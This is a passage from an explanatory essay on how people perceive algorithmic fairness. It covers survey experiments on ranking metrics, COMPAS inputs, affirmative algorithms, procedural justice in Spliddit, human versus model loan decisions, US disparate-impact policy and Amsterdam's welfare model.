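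The researchers scored each ranking on two metrics that extend demographic parity to ranked lists, with 0 as the fairest score and 1 as the least fair. Attribute rank parity compares how often each group's member ranks higher across all pairs made up of one student from each group. If four white students all rank above four black students, the white students come first in all 16 pairs, so the ranking scores 1. In that ranking, the white students receive $26,000 and the black students $10,000. The other metric, NDKL, measures how proportionally the groups are represented in the top place, the top two, the top three and so on, with the most weight on the highest places.

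Participants' ratings mostly followed the grades. When the groups were equal in size, participants favoured two rankings, both in order of grade. One had perfect scores on both metrics because high and low grades were spread evenly across the groups, while the other had the worst possible scores because every student in one group had better grades than every student in the other.

The conditions with unequal groups distinguish the effect of grades from that of the metrics more clearly. When the two students in the smaller group had the best grades, participants favoured ranking them first, even though this ranking got the worst score on both metrics. When the six students in the larger group had the best grades, participants did not favour ranking the other two first, although this ranking got exactly the same scores.

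The researchers found that the students' race made a significant difference to how participants rated only two of the rankings. One was the grade order when grades were widely spread, which 92% of participants rated positively when the six best students were black, compared with 70% when they were white. The other moved top students down to balance the groups, and 5% rated it positively when those students were black, compared with 18% when they were white. In both cases participants were more protective of black students.

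People also tolerated reordering better when it sacrificed less merit. With equal groups, they rated rankings as fairer when all grades were between 90 and 100 than when grades ranged from 60 to 100. In their comments, some participants wanted the committee to consider students' family circumstances, but also wanted to know how it had done so. Others doubted that low grades had much to do with class or minority status.

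The scenario encouraged participants to think in terms of equity, because it described the awards as merit scholarships and the grade was the only fact about an individual student that could justify a larger sum. Deutsch's account suggests that participants would have judged a hardship grant differently. The experiment shows that people will set aside a group metric when an award is meant to recognise merit, but it does not show how they weigh merit against need.

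### Why the groups differ

A good grade or repayment record is a sign of merit only if the person earned it. Someone who blames group B's lower repayment rate on past discrimination will judge the bank's approvals differently from someone who blames careless spending. The metrics don't measure these causes, and they can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same rule to everyone.

This last problem is called infra-marginality. A metric averages over everyone on one side of a cutoff, including people far from it, so its value can differ between groups with different mixes of risk even when the cutoff is the same. That is why approved applicants repaid at different rates in the two groups when the bank approved everyone with a calibrated score of 0.9 or 0.6. Applicants at the margin, with a score of 0.6, were equally likely to repay in both groups. Tong and colleagues use the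 term more broadly, for any underlying difference between groups that makes their metrics differ without unfair treatment.

They surveyed how people judge such differences in an AI system that detects cancer. Each of the 28 questions described two models, one trained only on patients of Race A and the other only on patients of Race B. The questions combined seven sets of accuracy figures for the models with four sets of figures for the amount of training data from each race. Participants then rated the fairness of three candidates for a final system covering both races. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. The three candidates were 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, and 88% for Race A but 78% for Race B.

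When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system with equal accuracy. When the question did not state the separate models' accuracy, they gave the highest rating to the candidate with equal accuracy at the higher level. But when the separate models differed by ten percentage points, they gave the highest average rating to the candidate that preserved the difference.

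Participants clearly preferred the preserved difference only over the candidate that gave both races the average accuracy, which would make the system worse for one of them. They weakly preferred it to equal accuracy at the higher level. Even a weak preference is puzzling, because a system that is 88% accurate for everyone is better for Race B than one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have rated the equally accurate system lower because they doubted that a single system could do so well for Race B.

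The amount of training data gave participants a clue to why accuracy differed between races. If Race A has 20 times as much data and better accuracy, the system may do badly for Race B because developers collected too little data. If Race A has more data but worse accuracy, a shortage of data cannot be the reason, and the cancer is probably harder to detect in Race A. Participants' ratings of the three candidates did not differ significantly in the first situation. In the second, they mostly rated the preserved difference as significantly fairer than the alternatives. This fits the idea that people accept a disparity more readily when they attribute it to the difficulty of the task. However, the researchers compared the candidates within each situation, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two situations directly.

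The participants were far from typical patients. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists in their university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 85 people in the analysis, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. Another 295 people started the survey but did not finish it or failed quality checks on their answers. People with less technical knowledge may not think of task difficulty when they see that a system works worse for one race. The candidates differed in accuracy but not in how often they diagnosed cancer, so the results apply to equal accuracy and not to demographic parity.

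### Which facts a model may use

Some people object to a model using certain facts about them, regardless of its results. The group metrics cannot detect this problem because they do not measure which facts a model uses.

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire. Participants read that judges in Broward County used a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. For each kind of information, they saw a sample question, such as whether the defendant's friends had ever been arrested, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was to use the answer. The table gives the ratings of the 196 participants from Mechanical Turk, excluding neutral answers. The other 380, who were more representative of the US population, ranked the ten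 kinds similarly but agreed with one another less.

| Information about the defendant | Average rating | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 40% | 51% |
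| Safety of the neighbourhood | 3.14 | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 21% | 71% |

Most of these participants thought five of the ten kinds of information were unfair to use, although none of them directly records a defendant's race or sex. Equalising COMPAS's error rates would not have addressed their objections.

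To find out why people gave these ratings, the researchers also asked participants how much they agreed with eight statements about each kind of information. They then calculated how a one-point increase in agreement with each statement changed the odds that a participant would call the information fair to use, holding the other seven answers constant.

| Statement about the information | Change in the odds of "fair" per point |
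|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the defendant to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Someone can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| The defendant can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can create a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Using it can harm a legally protected group | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |

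Relevance had by far the largest effect. For a participant with a 50% chance of answering "fair", one more point of relevance raises that chance to 71%, while one more point of control raises it to 54%. The researchers included control because some philosophers argue that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for their circumstances. That idea explains why participants would accept the use of a defendant's own criminal record and reject the use of the family's, but not why they were just as critical of using school records, over which defendants had at least some control.

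The last two rows of the table are only weak evidence that people do not care about discrimination. Race was not among the ten kinds of information. Someone who thinks that neighbourhood crime is a stand-in for race may also call it irrelevant, and the statistical model would then attribute the objection to relevance. In an earlier pilot survey, where people were asked directly for their reasons, at least 15% relied on each of the eight properties, including the two about protected groups.

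A simple statistical model correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk participants' fairness judgements from their answers to the eight statements alone. Always predicting "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people mostly reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts, especially about causes. Participants disagreed widely about whether some kinds of information could lead a defendant to breach bail, or could themselves result from belonging to a protected group. If the researchers are right, better evidence could settle many disputes about which information a model should use.

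There are reasons to doubt this hopeful conclusion. The same people gave both sets of answers, and someone who dislikes judging defendants by their friends may call the friends' arrests irrelevant for that reason. People answered the eight statements in much the same way when the survey did not mention fairness, but they could have had a moral reaction without being asked about it. Relevance is also partly a moral idea. Calling a fact relevant to a bail decision can mean that it helps predict what the defendant will do, or that a judge ought to consider it. People who use the word in the second sense have already made much of the fairness judgement that the model is supposed to predict.

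### Correcting for past injustice

If discrimination helped cause the differences between groups, a designer might try to correct for it. Lima and colleagues use the term "affirmative" for algorithms that do this by giving priority to members of historically marginalised groups. For example, researchers have suggested lower risk scores for defendants from over-policed groups, and lending programmes that make up for discriminatory housing policies.

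The experiment also included a discriminatory algorithm, which gave priority to historically privileged groups. Like the affirmative algorithm, it favoured one of two people with similar qualifications or criminal records, so the two algorithms differed only in whom they favoured. The researchers did not use the labels "affirmative" or "discriminatory" in the descriptions.

In the hiring scenario, participants rated the affirmative algorithm below the "fair" one but above the discriminatory one on fairness, objectivity, trust and support. In the bail scenario, they rated it no better than the discriminatory one. This is surprising because applicants compete for interviews, whereas releasing one defendant does not directly keep another in jail. Participants may have worried more about public safety than about the defendant who was not released, but the researchers did not test this.

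Liberals' greater support for the affirmative algorithm was clear only in hiring. In the bail scenario, the clearest division was by race. White participants rated the affirmative algorithm lower than other participants did on all four measures, although the two groups hardly differed in their views of the other algorithms. These effects were small, accounting for about 2% to 3% of the variation in answers.

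Lima and colleagues trace these divisions to beliefs about who is marginalised. Asked to name marginalised groups, 81.6% of participants mentioned racial minorities, but only 15.6% mentioned people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities in both scenarios, and white participants were less likely to in the bail scenario. The explanation is plausible, because a person who does not think a group has suffered an injustice has no reason to want it corrected. But the analysis mainly shows that the same kinds of people differed on both questions. It does not show that naming a group led anyone to support an affirmative algorithm.

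Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that employers or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups. This made no significant difference to their views of any algorithm. Two paragraphs are a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that disputes over fairness will end once people know the facts.

The same disagreement runs through US policy on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones, unless it has a legitimate business justification. Under this doctrine, the bank might have to justify its unequal approval rates, and could reply that the groups repay at different rates. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the recent changes, traces the doctrine in federal credit rules back to 1977. It also describes an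 April 2025 executive order telling agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then dropped the doctrine from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It also restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to correct for past disadvantage. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing the doctrine. However, mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unaffected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Mortgage lenders have sued to stop New Jersey's disparate-impact rules (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit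 to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to reverse the federal change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### When identical treatment is the mistake

It is sometimes wrong for a model to ignore group membership, though opponents of corrective algorithms usually want it to. Suppose a clothing shop bans headwear at work and interviews two people, one in a baseball cap and the other in a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the shop may refuse the cap but generally not the hijab. An AI system that advises the manager to treat both the same gives bad legal advice.

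*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in language models. Its examples include Google's Gemini, which became notorious for producing pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude, which wrongly answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated differences between groups as unfair. A model could get a perfect score on those 32 by always ignoring group membership.

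They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. Two scores summarise the answers:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions between groups that should be treated alike)

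Suppose a model picks out the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, but also picks out a group in 200 of the 1,000 questions that don't call for one. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treats the groups alike has a difference awareness of zero.

The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

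When the researchers added standard anti-bias instructions to their questions, such as a warning that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics, difference awareness fell in almost every case. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it replied that neither men nor women were. Instructions to pay more attention to differences improved difference awareness but also led models to distinguish between groups that they should have treated alike.

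Wang and colleagues did not ask the public what the right answers were. Four of their sets rest on law, statistics or other facts, so the answers are fairly hard to dispute. The other four rest on values, and the researchers accept that people may reject those answers. In one of these, the question is whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit members of a particular group into an occupation, and the researchers count "yes" as correct for some underrepresented minorities. Many of the conservatives in the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues would probably disagree, so they would see a model as biased if it gave the answer scored as correct, and as fair if it didn't.

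## How a decision is made: voice, explanation and respect

An applicant who is refused a loan might accept the bank's error rates and the facts its model uses, but still feel unfairly treated because nobody listened, gave a reason or answered a letter. Psychologists studied complaints like these long before banks used algorithms. Procedural, interpersonal and informational fairness, the three dimensions that do not concern who gets the loans, come from their work.

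### Where the three dimensions come from

Until 1975, justice researchers mostly studied whether people thought outcomes were fair. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, trace the change to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's 1975 book about legal disputes. Thibaut and Walker distinguished a process stage, in which both sides present their cases, from a decision stage, in which a third party such as an arbitrator rules. Process control is a person's influence over the process stage, and decision control is influence over the ruling.

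They found that people would give up decision control as long as they kept process control, meaning the freedom and time to present their own arguments. Researchers call this the voice effect, and Colquitt and colleagues rank it among the most replicated findings in the field. A bank that lets applicants explain a missed payment gives them some process control, even though the bank alone decides.

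In 1980 Gerald Leventhal extended the idea beyond legal disputes and proposed six rules that a procedure should follow if people are to see it as fair. In the loan case they come to this:

| Leventhal's rule | What it asks of the bank |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Apply the same procedure to every applicant, this month and next |
| Freedom from bias | Keep anyone with a stake in a particular result out of the decision |
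| Accuracy | Collect and use correct information |
| Correctability | Offer a way to reverse a wrong decision |
| Ethicality | Respect moral standards, for example about privacy |
| Representation | Take account of the views of the groups affected |

A model easily meets the consistency rule because it normally gives the same answer to the same application. Whether it meets the correctability rule depends on what the bank builds around the model. Equalized odds differs from Leventhal's accuracy rule, which is about the information that goes into a decision. A bank could achieve equal error rates with equally poor records on both groups.

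Bies and Moag added the third element in 1986. According to *Organizational Justice*, they were examining recruitment and drew attention to how decision-makers treat people while carrying out a procedure. Researchers later split this treatment into interpersonal (respect) and informational (explanation) dimensions.

People may not distinguish between these dimensions when they fill in a survey. Colquitt and colleagues cite two studies of employees in which ratings of procedural and distributive fairness correlated at 0.72 and 0.74. But in their own analysis of 183 studies, they found that each dimension helped explain how fair people thought things were. People also seem to accept bad news more readily when they think the procedure was fair. *High procedural fairness* describes a pattern in which employees' support for a decision depends less on whether it favours them when they consider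 the procedure fair. If loan applicants react in the same way, a bank could reduce resentment by using a procedure they consider fair, even if it approved no more loans.

### Two banks with the same results

Suppose that Elm Bank and Oak Bank use the same loan model on identical groups of applicants. Elm Bank lets applicants check their records before it decides, tells rejected applicants the main reasons, and gives them the name of an employee who hears appeals. Oak Bank sends a one-line refusal from an address that does not accept replies. Suppose also that no Elm Bank applicant finds a mistake or wins an appeal this year.

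Both banks approve the same people, so they score the same on every group metric. But Elm Bank gives applicants a voice and a way to correct errors, which are parts of procedural fairness. It also explains its decisions and treats people as if their objections matter. Applicants who saw the identical results could still reasonably call Elm Bank fair and Oak Bank unfair.

In practice, some appeals would succeed, so a better procedure could produce a worse fairness score. The model wrongly refuses 12 repayers in group A and 6 in group B. If 6 of those in group A appeal successfully and nobody in group B appeals, the bank will approve 90% of group A's repayers but still only 80% of group B's. Its decisions will no longer satisfy equal opportunity, even though it has corrected six mistakes.

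### A provably fair division that people found unfair

*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) is the clearest study of this gap, though it does not involve predictions or demographic groups. It examines Spliddit, a website that divides rent, chores, goods or credit for joint work among the people who share them. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and his students at Carnegie Mellon University built the site using algorithms whose fairness properties mathematicians and economists had proved.

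One of those properties is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. In symbols, for every pair of people i and j,

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ)

where Aᵢ is what person i receives, Aⱼ is what person j receives, and vᵢ is the value that person i puts on each share. Only i's own opinion counts on both sides of the comparison.

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben have four snacks to divide, and each spreads 1,000 points over the snacks to show how much they want each one.

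| | Chocolate | Chips | Popcorn | Candy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben's points | 300 | 250 | 250 | 200 |

If Ana gets the chocolate and Ben gets everything else, each values their own share at 700 points and the other's at 300, so the division is envy-free. It is also efficient, because no other division would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. But Ben gets three snacks and Ana gets one, so an onlooker who counts snacks will think that Ana has lost out.

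An envy-free division is not always possible with whole items. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2023) gives the example of two people and a single valuable item, which only one of them can have. Computer scientists therefore often settle for envy-freeness up to one item, where any envy would disappear if the envied person gave up one item. Lee and Baykal describe Spliddit's division of goods as envy-free, but because no algorithm can guarantee this for whole items, a few of their participants may have had good reason for envy even by the mathematical standard.

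The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the users. Lee and Baykal identify four:

- Users want to get as much as possible for themselves.
- The numbers they enter show what they really want.
- They all care equally strongly about the result, since everyone gets the same number of points.
- They do not mind what others receive as long as they are satisfied with their own share.

In the first study, 55 people in groups of two to five used Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or the credit for a guessing game. The rent and chores were imaginary, but the snacks were real, and the shares of credit determined how participants split a $10 prize. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the result was fair on a seven-point scale, with an average of 5.04 for their own result and 4.95 for the whole group's. Thirty percent rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's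 result 4 or lower. Lee and Baykal describe these ratings as less than fair, but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of those participants may have had no firm view.

Interviews showed how the assumptions failed. About two thirds of participants thought that money, items or work should be evenly distributed, even if everyone got what they had asked for. One who had received more said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair", a complaint that self-interest can't explain. Hosseini reports a similar result from bargaining experiments by Herreiner and Puppe, in which people cared mainly about avoiding inequality and treated envy-freeness as secondary.

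Other participants wanted to give something up. They mentioned respect for older people or for someone short of money. One said he would adjust his share once he knew other people's reasons, but Spliddit has no place to enter them. Even a person who hardly cared about the snacks had to spend the full 1,000 points, so the algorithm treated mild and strong preferences alike.

An algorithm that is provably fair given the preferences people enter can still treat them unfairly if those preferences are inaccurate. The numbers participants entered into Spliddit were unreliable. To divide chores, Spliddit picks one at random and asks users to compare all the others with it. One participant hated dishwashing, which was the baseline, and avoided choosing it in any comparison. Some participants deliberately entered misleading numbers to win the item they wanted or to help someone else get theirs.

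But some participants saw advantages in having a computer decide. Nine considered Spliddit fairer because it was objective, and 14 thought it useful when a conversation would be awkward, such as telling someone they had done less work than the rest.

### Dividing chores by discussion

The second study compared Spliddit with discussion. Lee and Baykal asked 103 people to prepare a kitchen for an imaginary party by doing real chores such as washing 11 dishes, mopping the floor and sorting 80 academic papers. In 16 groups, participants entered their preferences privately and Spliddit assigned the chores. Another 17 groups had up to ten minutes to divide them by talking. Participants then did their chores.

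People who had talked gave an average rating of 6.0 both to their own share and to the division for the whole group. Those who had used Spliddit rated their own share at 4.76. For their rating of the whole group's division, the paper gives a mean of 4 with a standard error of 4.31, which must be a mistake, because 50 answers between 1 and 7 cannot produce a standard error that large. The mean was probably 4.31. Unlike 4, that value fits the reported test statistic (F = 29.6) if the standard error was about the same as in the discussion groups.

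The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a voice, because the two sets of groups also reached different divisions. People who talked could break up the dullest jobs or match chores to skills. One participant who had worked in kitchens chose to make the lemonade because he could juice lemons quickly. Some of these divisions may have been better. Spliddit's users also had some process control, since they entered their own preferences, but they could not explain those preferences or hear anyone else's.

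Discussion also changed how people interpreted the result. Fourteen participants assumed that others must be content because they had agreed to their chores. That inference is risky, since a shy person may agree without being content. Participants who described themselves as influential in groups thought discussion produced a much fairer result for the group than Spliddit did, while those with little influence saw less difference (p = 0.05). One participant admitted that taking the lead had secured them first pick of the chores. Discussion may therefore look fairest to the people who lead it, although influence made no detectable difference to how people rated their own share.

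The finding that people with more programming knowledge thought less of Spliddit is weaker. It applied only to their own share and was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The researchers had predicted the opposite.

### Explaining a result and letting people change it

If people object to an algorithm because they don't understand it or can't challenge it, an organisation can offer explanations and appeals. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested both with Spliddit by asking 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks they could keep.

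Participants first entered their preferences and rated the result. The researchers then showed them a step-by-step description of how the algorithm worked and what it guaranteed, which they call standards clarity. They followed this with an outcome explanation, a grid that showed how many points everyone had given each snack and who had received it. After rating the result again, participants could try out other divisions on their own and then agree on a final one as a group. The researchers call this outcome control, the power to appeal or change a decision. Participants then gave a third set of ratings.

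Lee and colleagues report the ratings separately for people who had started out satisfied and those who had not. This makes the effects hard to read, because people who begin with extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway. Combining the two sets gives these averages:

| Stage | Own share | Whole group's division |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After both explanations | 5.19 | 5.04 |
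| After adjustment and discussion | 6.00 | 5.92 |

Explanation barely changed the average ratings. In interviews, participants said that the description of the standard had not by itself made them trust the algorithm or see the result as fair. The survey can't confirm this because participants did not rate the result between the description and the grid, but their comments suggest that a bank's leaflet about equalized odds would do little to increase trust or perceived fairness.

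The grid had a stronger effect, but in both directions. It reassured some people that the others had wanted what they received. One woman had wondered whether her experiment partner let her have so many snacks because she was a woman, but then saw that he had wanted only a few kinds. Seeing how their own numbers had led to the result made 42 participants feel partly responsible for it, and they rated their share as fairer.

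However, 30 participants saw an inequality in the grid. Spliddit's algorithm chooses the division with the highest product of everyone's points. Suppose one division gives three people 600, 600 and 300 points, and another gives each of them 450. The products are 108 million and about 91 million, so the algorithm chooses the unequal division. Some participants did not object to this rule when they read about it and rejected it only when they saw the division it produced.

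Letting people change the result raised the ratings much more. Only 22% of the groups, or about five, changed the division. In the others, participants often tried alternatives and found that none was clearly better. They also heard the reasons for the scores, which the numbers alone could not show. For example, one participant thought that someone who wanted a snack for her flight should have it.

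This is good evidence that ratings can rise without a change in the outcome, but it doesn't show which part of the last stage mattered. Participants gained control, discussed the result and saw the problem for a third time, always in the same order and without a comparison group. The stakes were also low, and participants could renegotiate within a friendly group, which a refused borrower can't do.

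Explanations could even make it harder to object. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and both were happy with the exchange. A third person pointed out that it would lower the giver's score, and the group left the division unchanged. Seven participants found it hard to express their dissatisfaction because, by the numbers, they had done well.

Explanations of individual decisions have had similarly mixed results in other studies. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Kizilcec of an algorithm that adjusted grades students had given one another. Explaining how the algorithm worked increased trust, but adding the original grades and the adjustments to the explanation reduced trust among students who had received less than they expected. Lee and colleagues also report that Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation for insurance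 decisions and found that style had no effect on perceived fairness. This may be partly because each style told people only about their own result and didn't compare it with anyone else's. Spliddit's grid provided that comparison, and it made some participants more critical.

An explanation that lowers fairness ratings can still be useful if it helps people notice a real inequality. Explanations that raise ratings may also lead people to approve of a bad system.

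### The same prediction from a person or a machine

In the Spliddit studies, people who talked got different results as well as a different procedure, which makes the effect of the procedure hard to isolate. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) kept the decisions identical and changed only who was said to have made them. Its 179 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw predictions about ten loan applicants, five men and five women, and then learned who had repaid. Half read that the predictions came from a "credit analyst" and half that they came from a "statistical model".

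Eight of the ten applicants repaid, and the supposed analyst or model was wrong about four of them. In the biased version, all four were women. In the unbiased version, two were women and two were men, so the predictions satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity for these ten applicants.

Across both versions, participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's, by about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the analyst would give a higher rating than one who saw the model about 59% of the time. The model also got lower ratings for accuracy, for whether a bank should use it and even for how well people understood its predictions, although everyone had the same information.

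Before the first mistake, participants rated the analyst and the model about equally fair. When they saw a mistake in the biased version, their fairness ratings fell significantly further for the model than for the analyst. In the unbiased version, the difference was not significant. With only about 45 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and a significant result in one version but not the other does not prove that bias widened the gap. Still, the evidence that people judged the model more harshly is weaker for the technically fair version.

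Written comments followed the same pattern. Among participants whose comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those who saw the model called it unfair, compared with 9% of those who saw the analyst. Two people praised the analyst as fair after seeing the analyst refuse every woman who would have repaid.

The wording may have contributed to the gap, since "credit analyst" suggests a trained professional, while a "statistical model" could be of any quality. Comparing the analyst with a well-tested commercial model might have produced a smaller gap.

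Esch and colleagues found no gap in their 2026 field experiment, in which German students were told that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned their topics. The two results may be compatible, because the students saw no list of obvious mistakes, and Mok and colleagues also found no gap before the first mistake. If that is the explanation, people mainly forgive algorithms less, rather than rejecting them from the outset. But the experiments also differed in country, stakes and type of decision, so this is only one possible explanation.

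### How much a person needs to be involved

Most organisations can combine human and machine decision-making. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) studied how much human involvement people want. Each of 1,598 Americans read about one of four procedures, applied to three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. They rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the results of any decision.

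| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, without an algorithm | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A person who always does their own analysis as well | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm, which nobody can overrule | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People preferred the combination in which a person always analysed the case too. They rated the algorithm alone lowest, though still above the midpoint. The differences were small, with average ratings at most 0.56 points apart. The sample was 63% male and came from Mechanical Turk, so the exact figures may not apply to the general public.

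Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. Expected accuracy explained much of the preference for combining a person with an algorithm, but not the low ratings for the algorithm alone. Participants expected the algorithm to be about as accurate as a person and still thought it less fair. This is some evidence that they wanted a human decision for reasons other than avoiding mistakes.

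A person who usually follows the algorithm was rated about the same as a person working without one. An organisation could therefore gain some approval by adding an employee who rarely checks anything. In this experiment, that employee could at least overrule the algorithm, which gives people more protection than if the algorithm's decision were final.

Policing was an exception, as participants considered a police officer no fairer than an algorithm. The researchers suggest that this reflects lost trust in the police after repeated abuses. How much people value human judgement seems to depend on who they imagine making the decision.

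### Whether people are judging fairness or machines

A sceptic could say that these studies measure dislike of machines, which participants call unfairness because the survey asks about fairness. The Toronto experiment gives this objection some support. The procedure was the same in both conditions, since neither the analyst nor the model listened to applicants, explained its reasoning or heard appeals. Ratings for accuracy and understanding fell along with those for fairness, as one would expect if people thought less of the model in general.

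Other evidence, however, suggests that people do not dislike machines in general. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach list several studies in which people preferred the algorithm. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered university admissions by an algorithm fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force employed too few black officers. Nagtegaal found that public employees thought algorithms fairer for simple tasks and people fairer for complex ones. These preferences make sense if people are judging the procedure, by asking who is more likely to be biased or to understand a complicated case.

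The follow-up study of Spliddit also counts against the objection. The algorithm was the same throughout, and most groups kept the division it had proposed, but the ratings rose once people could discuss and change it. Someone who simply disliked computers would have had little reason to change their mind. Participants may have stopped seeing the division as the computer's because they had approved it themselves. But the power to approve a decision is what Thibaut and Walker meant by decision control, so even then the ratings rose because of a change in procedure.

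Dislike of machines and concern about procedure are hard to separate, partly because participants assume details that surveys don't state. Those who read about a credit analyst may imagine someone they could telephone, while those who read about a model may imagine an automatic reply. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some loan applicants that an officer had decided and others that a model had, and giving half of each group the right to appeal to a person. If the right to appeal closed the gap in perceived fairness, people would mainly have been objecting to the lack of recourse. If the gap remained, the sceptic would have a stronger case. None of the experiments described here varied both the decision-maker and the right to appeal.

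## Social acceptability: whether the system should be used at all

Social acceptability concerns whether society judges a particular use of a system to be justified. A right of appeal helps people who think a model got their case wrong, but it does little for those who think the organisation should not be scoring people for that purpose at all.

### How acceptability differs from acceptance, trust, legality and fairness

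People who need welfare will apply for it whatever software the city uses, so a steady flow of applications is not evidence that they think the software is justified. Trust, the expectation that a system will do what its owner promises, does not imply approval either. Someone may oppose police facial recognition because they trust it to pick out the right faces. The law can also differ from public opinion, by allowing a use that most people reject or banning one that most people would tolerate.

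People can see a policy as fair and still find it unacceptable, though the two judgments are easily confused. Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department visited every applicant's home, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Like the lending lottery, this policy satisfied both demographic parity and equalized odds. A resident could agree that the visits treated everyone alike but object to officials inspecting the homes of people they had no reason to suspect.

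A fairness metric compares groups, so it doesn't measure what they have in common. The gap between groups is zero whether a model wrongly flags 1% of honest people in each group or 40%. The metric also doesn't account for the model's purpose. A city could build one model to find people who claim welfare without being entitled to it, and another to find people who are entitled to it but have never applied. Both could produce the same rates, but residents would probably feel very differently about them.

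Anyone deciding whether a model's use is justified needs to know how many honest people it flags across all groups, but someone still has to judge how many needless investigations are too many. Unequal treatment can also be a reason to reject a system, so passing a fairness metric may be necessary for acceptability but not sufficient.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, reached a similar conclusion about the law in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes her example of a hiring algorithm that selects more men than women. A metric can measure the difference, but it cannot show whether the difference is justified, which population the results should be compared with, or how the outcome affects the women who are not selected.

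### The test Amsterdam chose for its welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to predict which welfare applications were worth investigating. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits, but not their nationality or gender. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it made its predictions.

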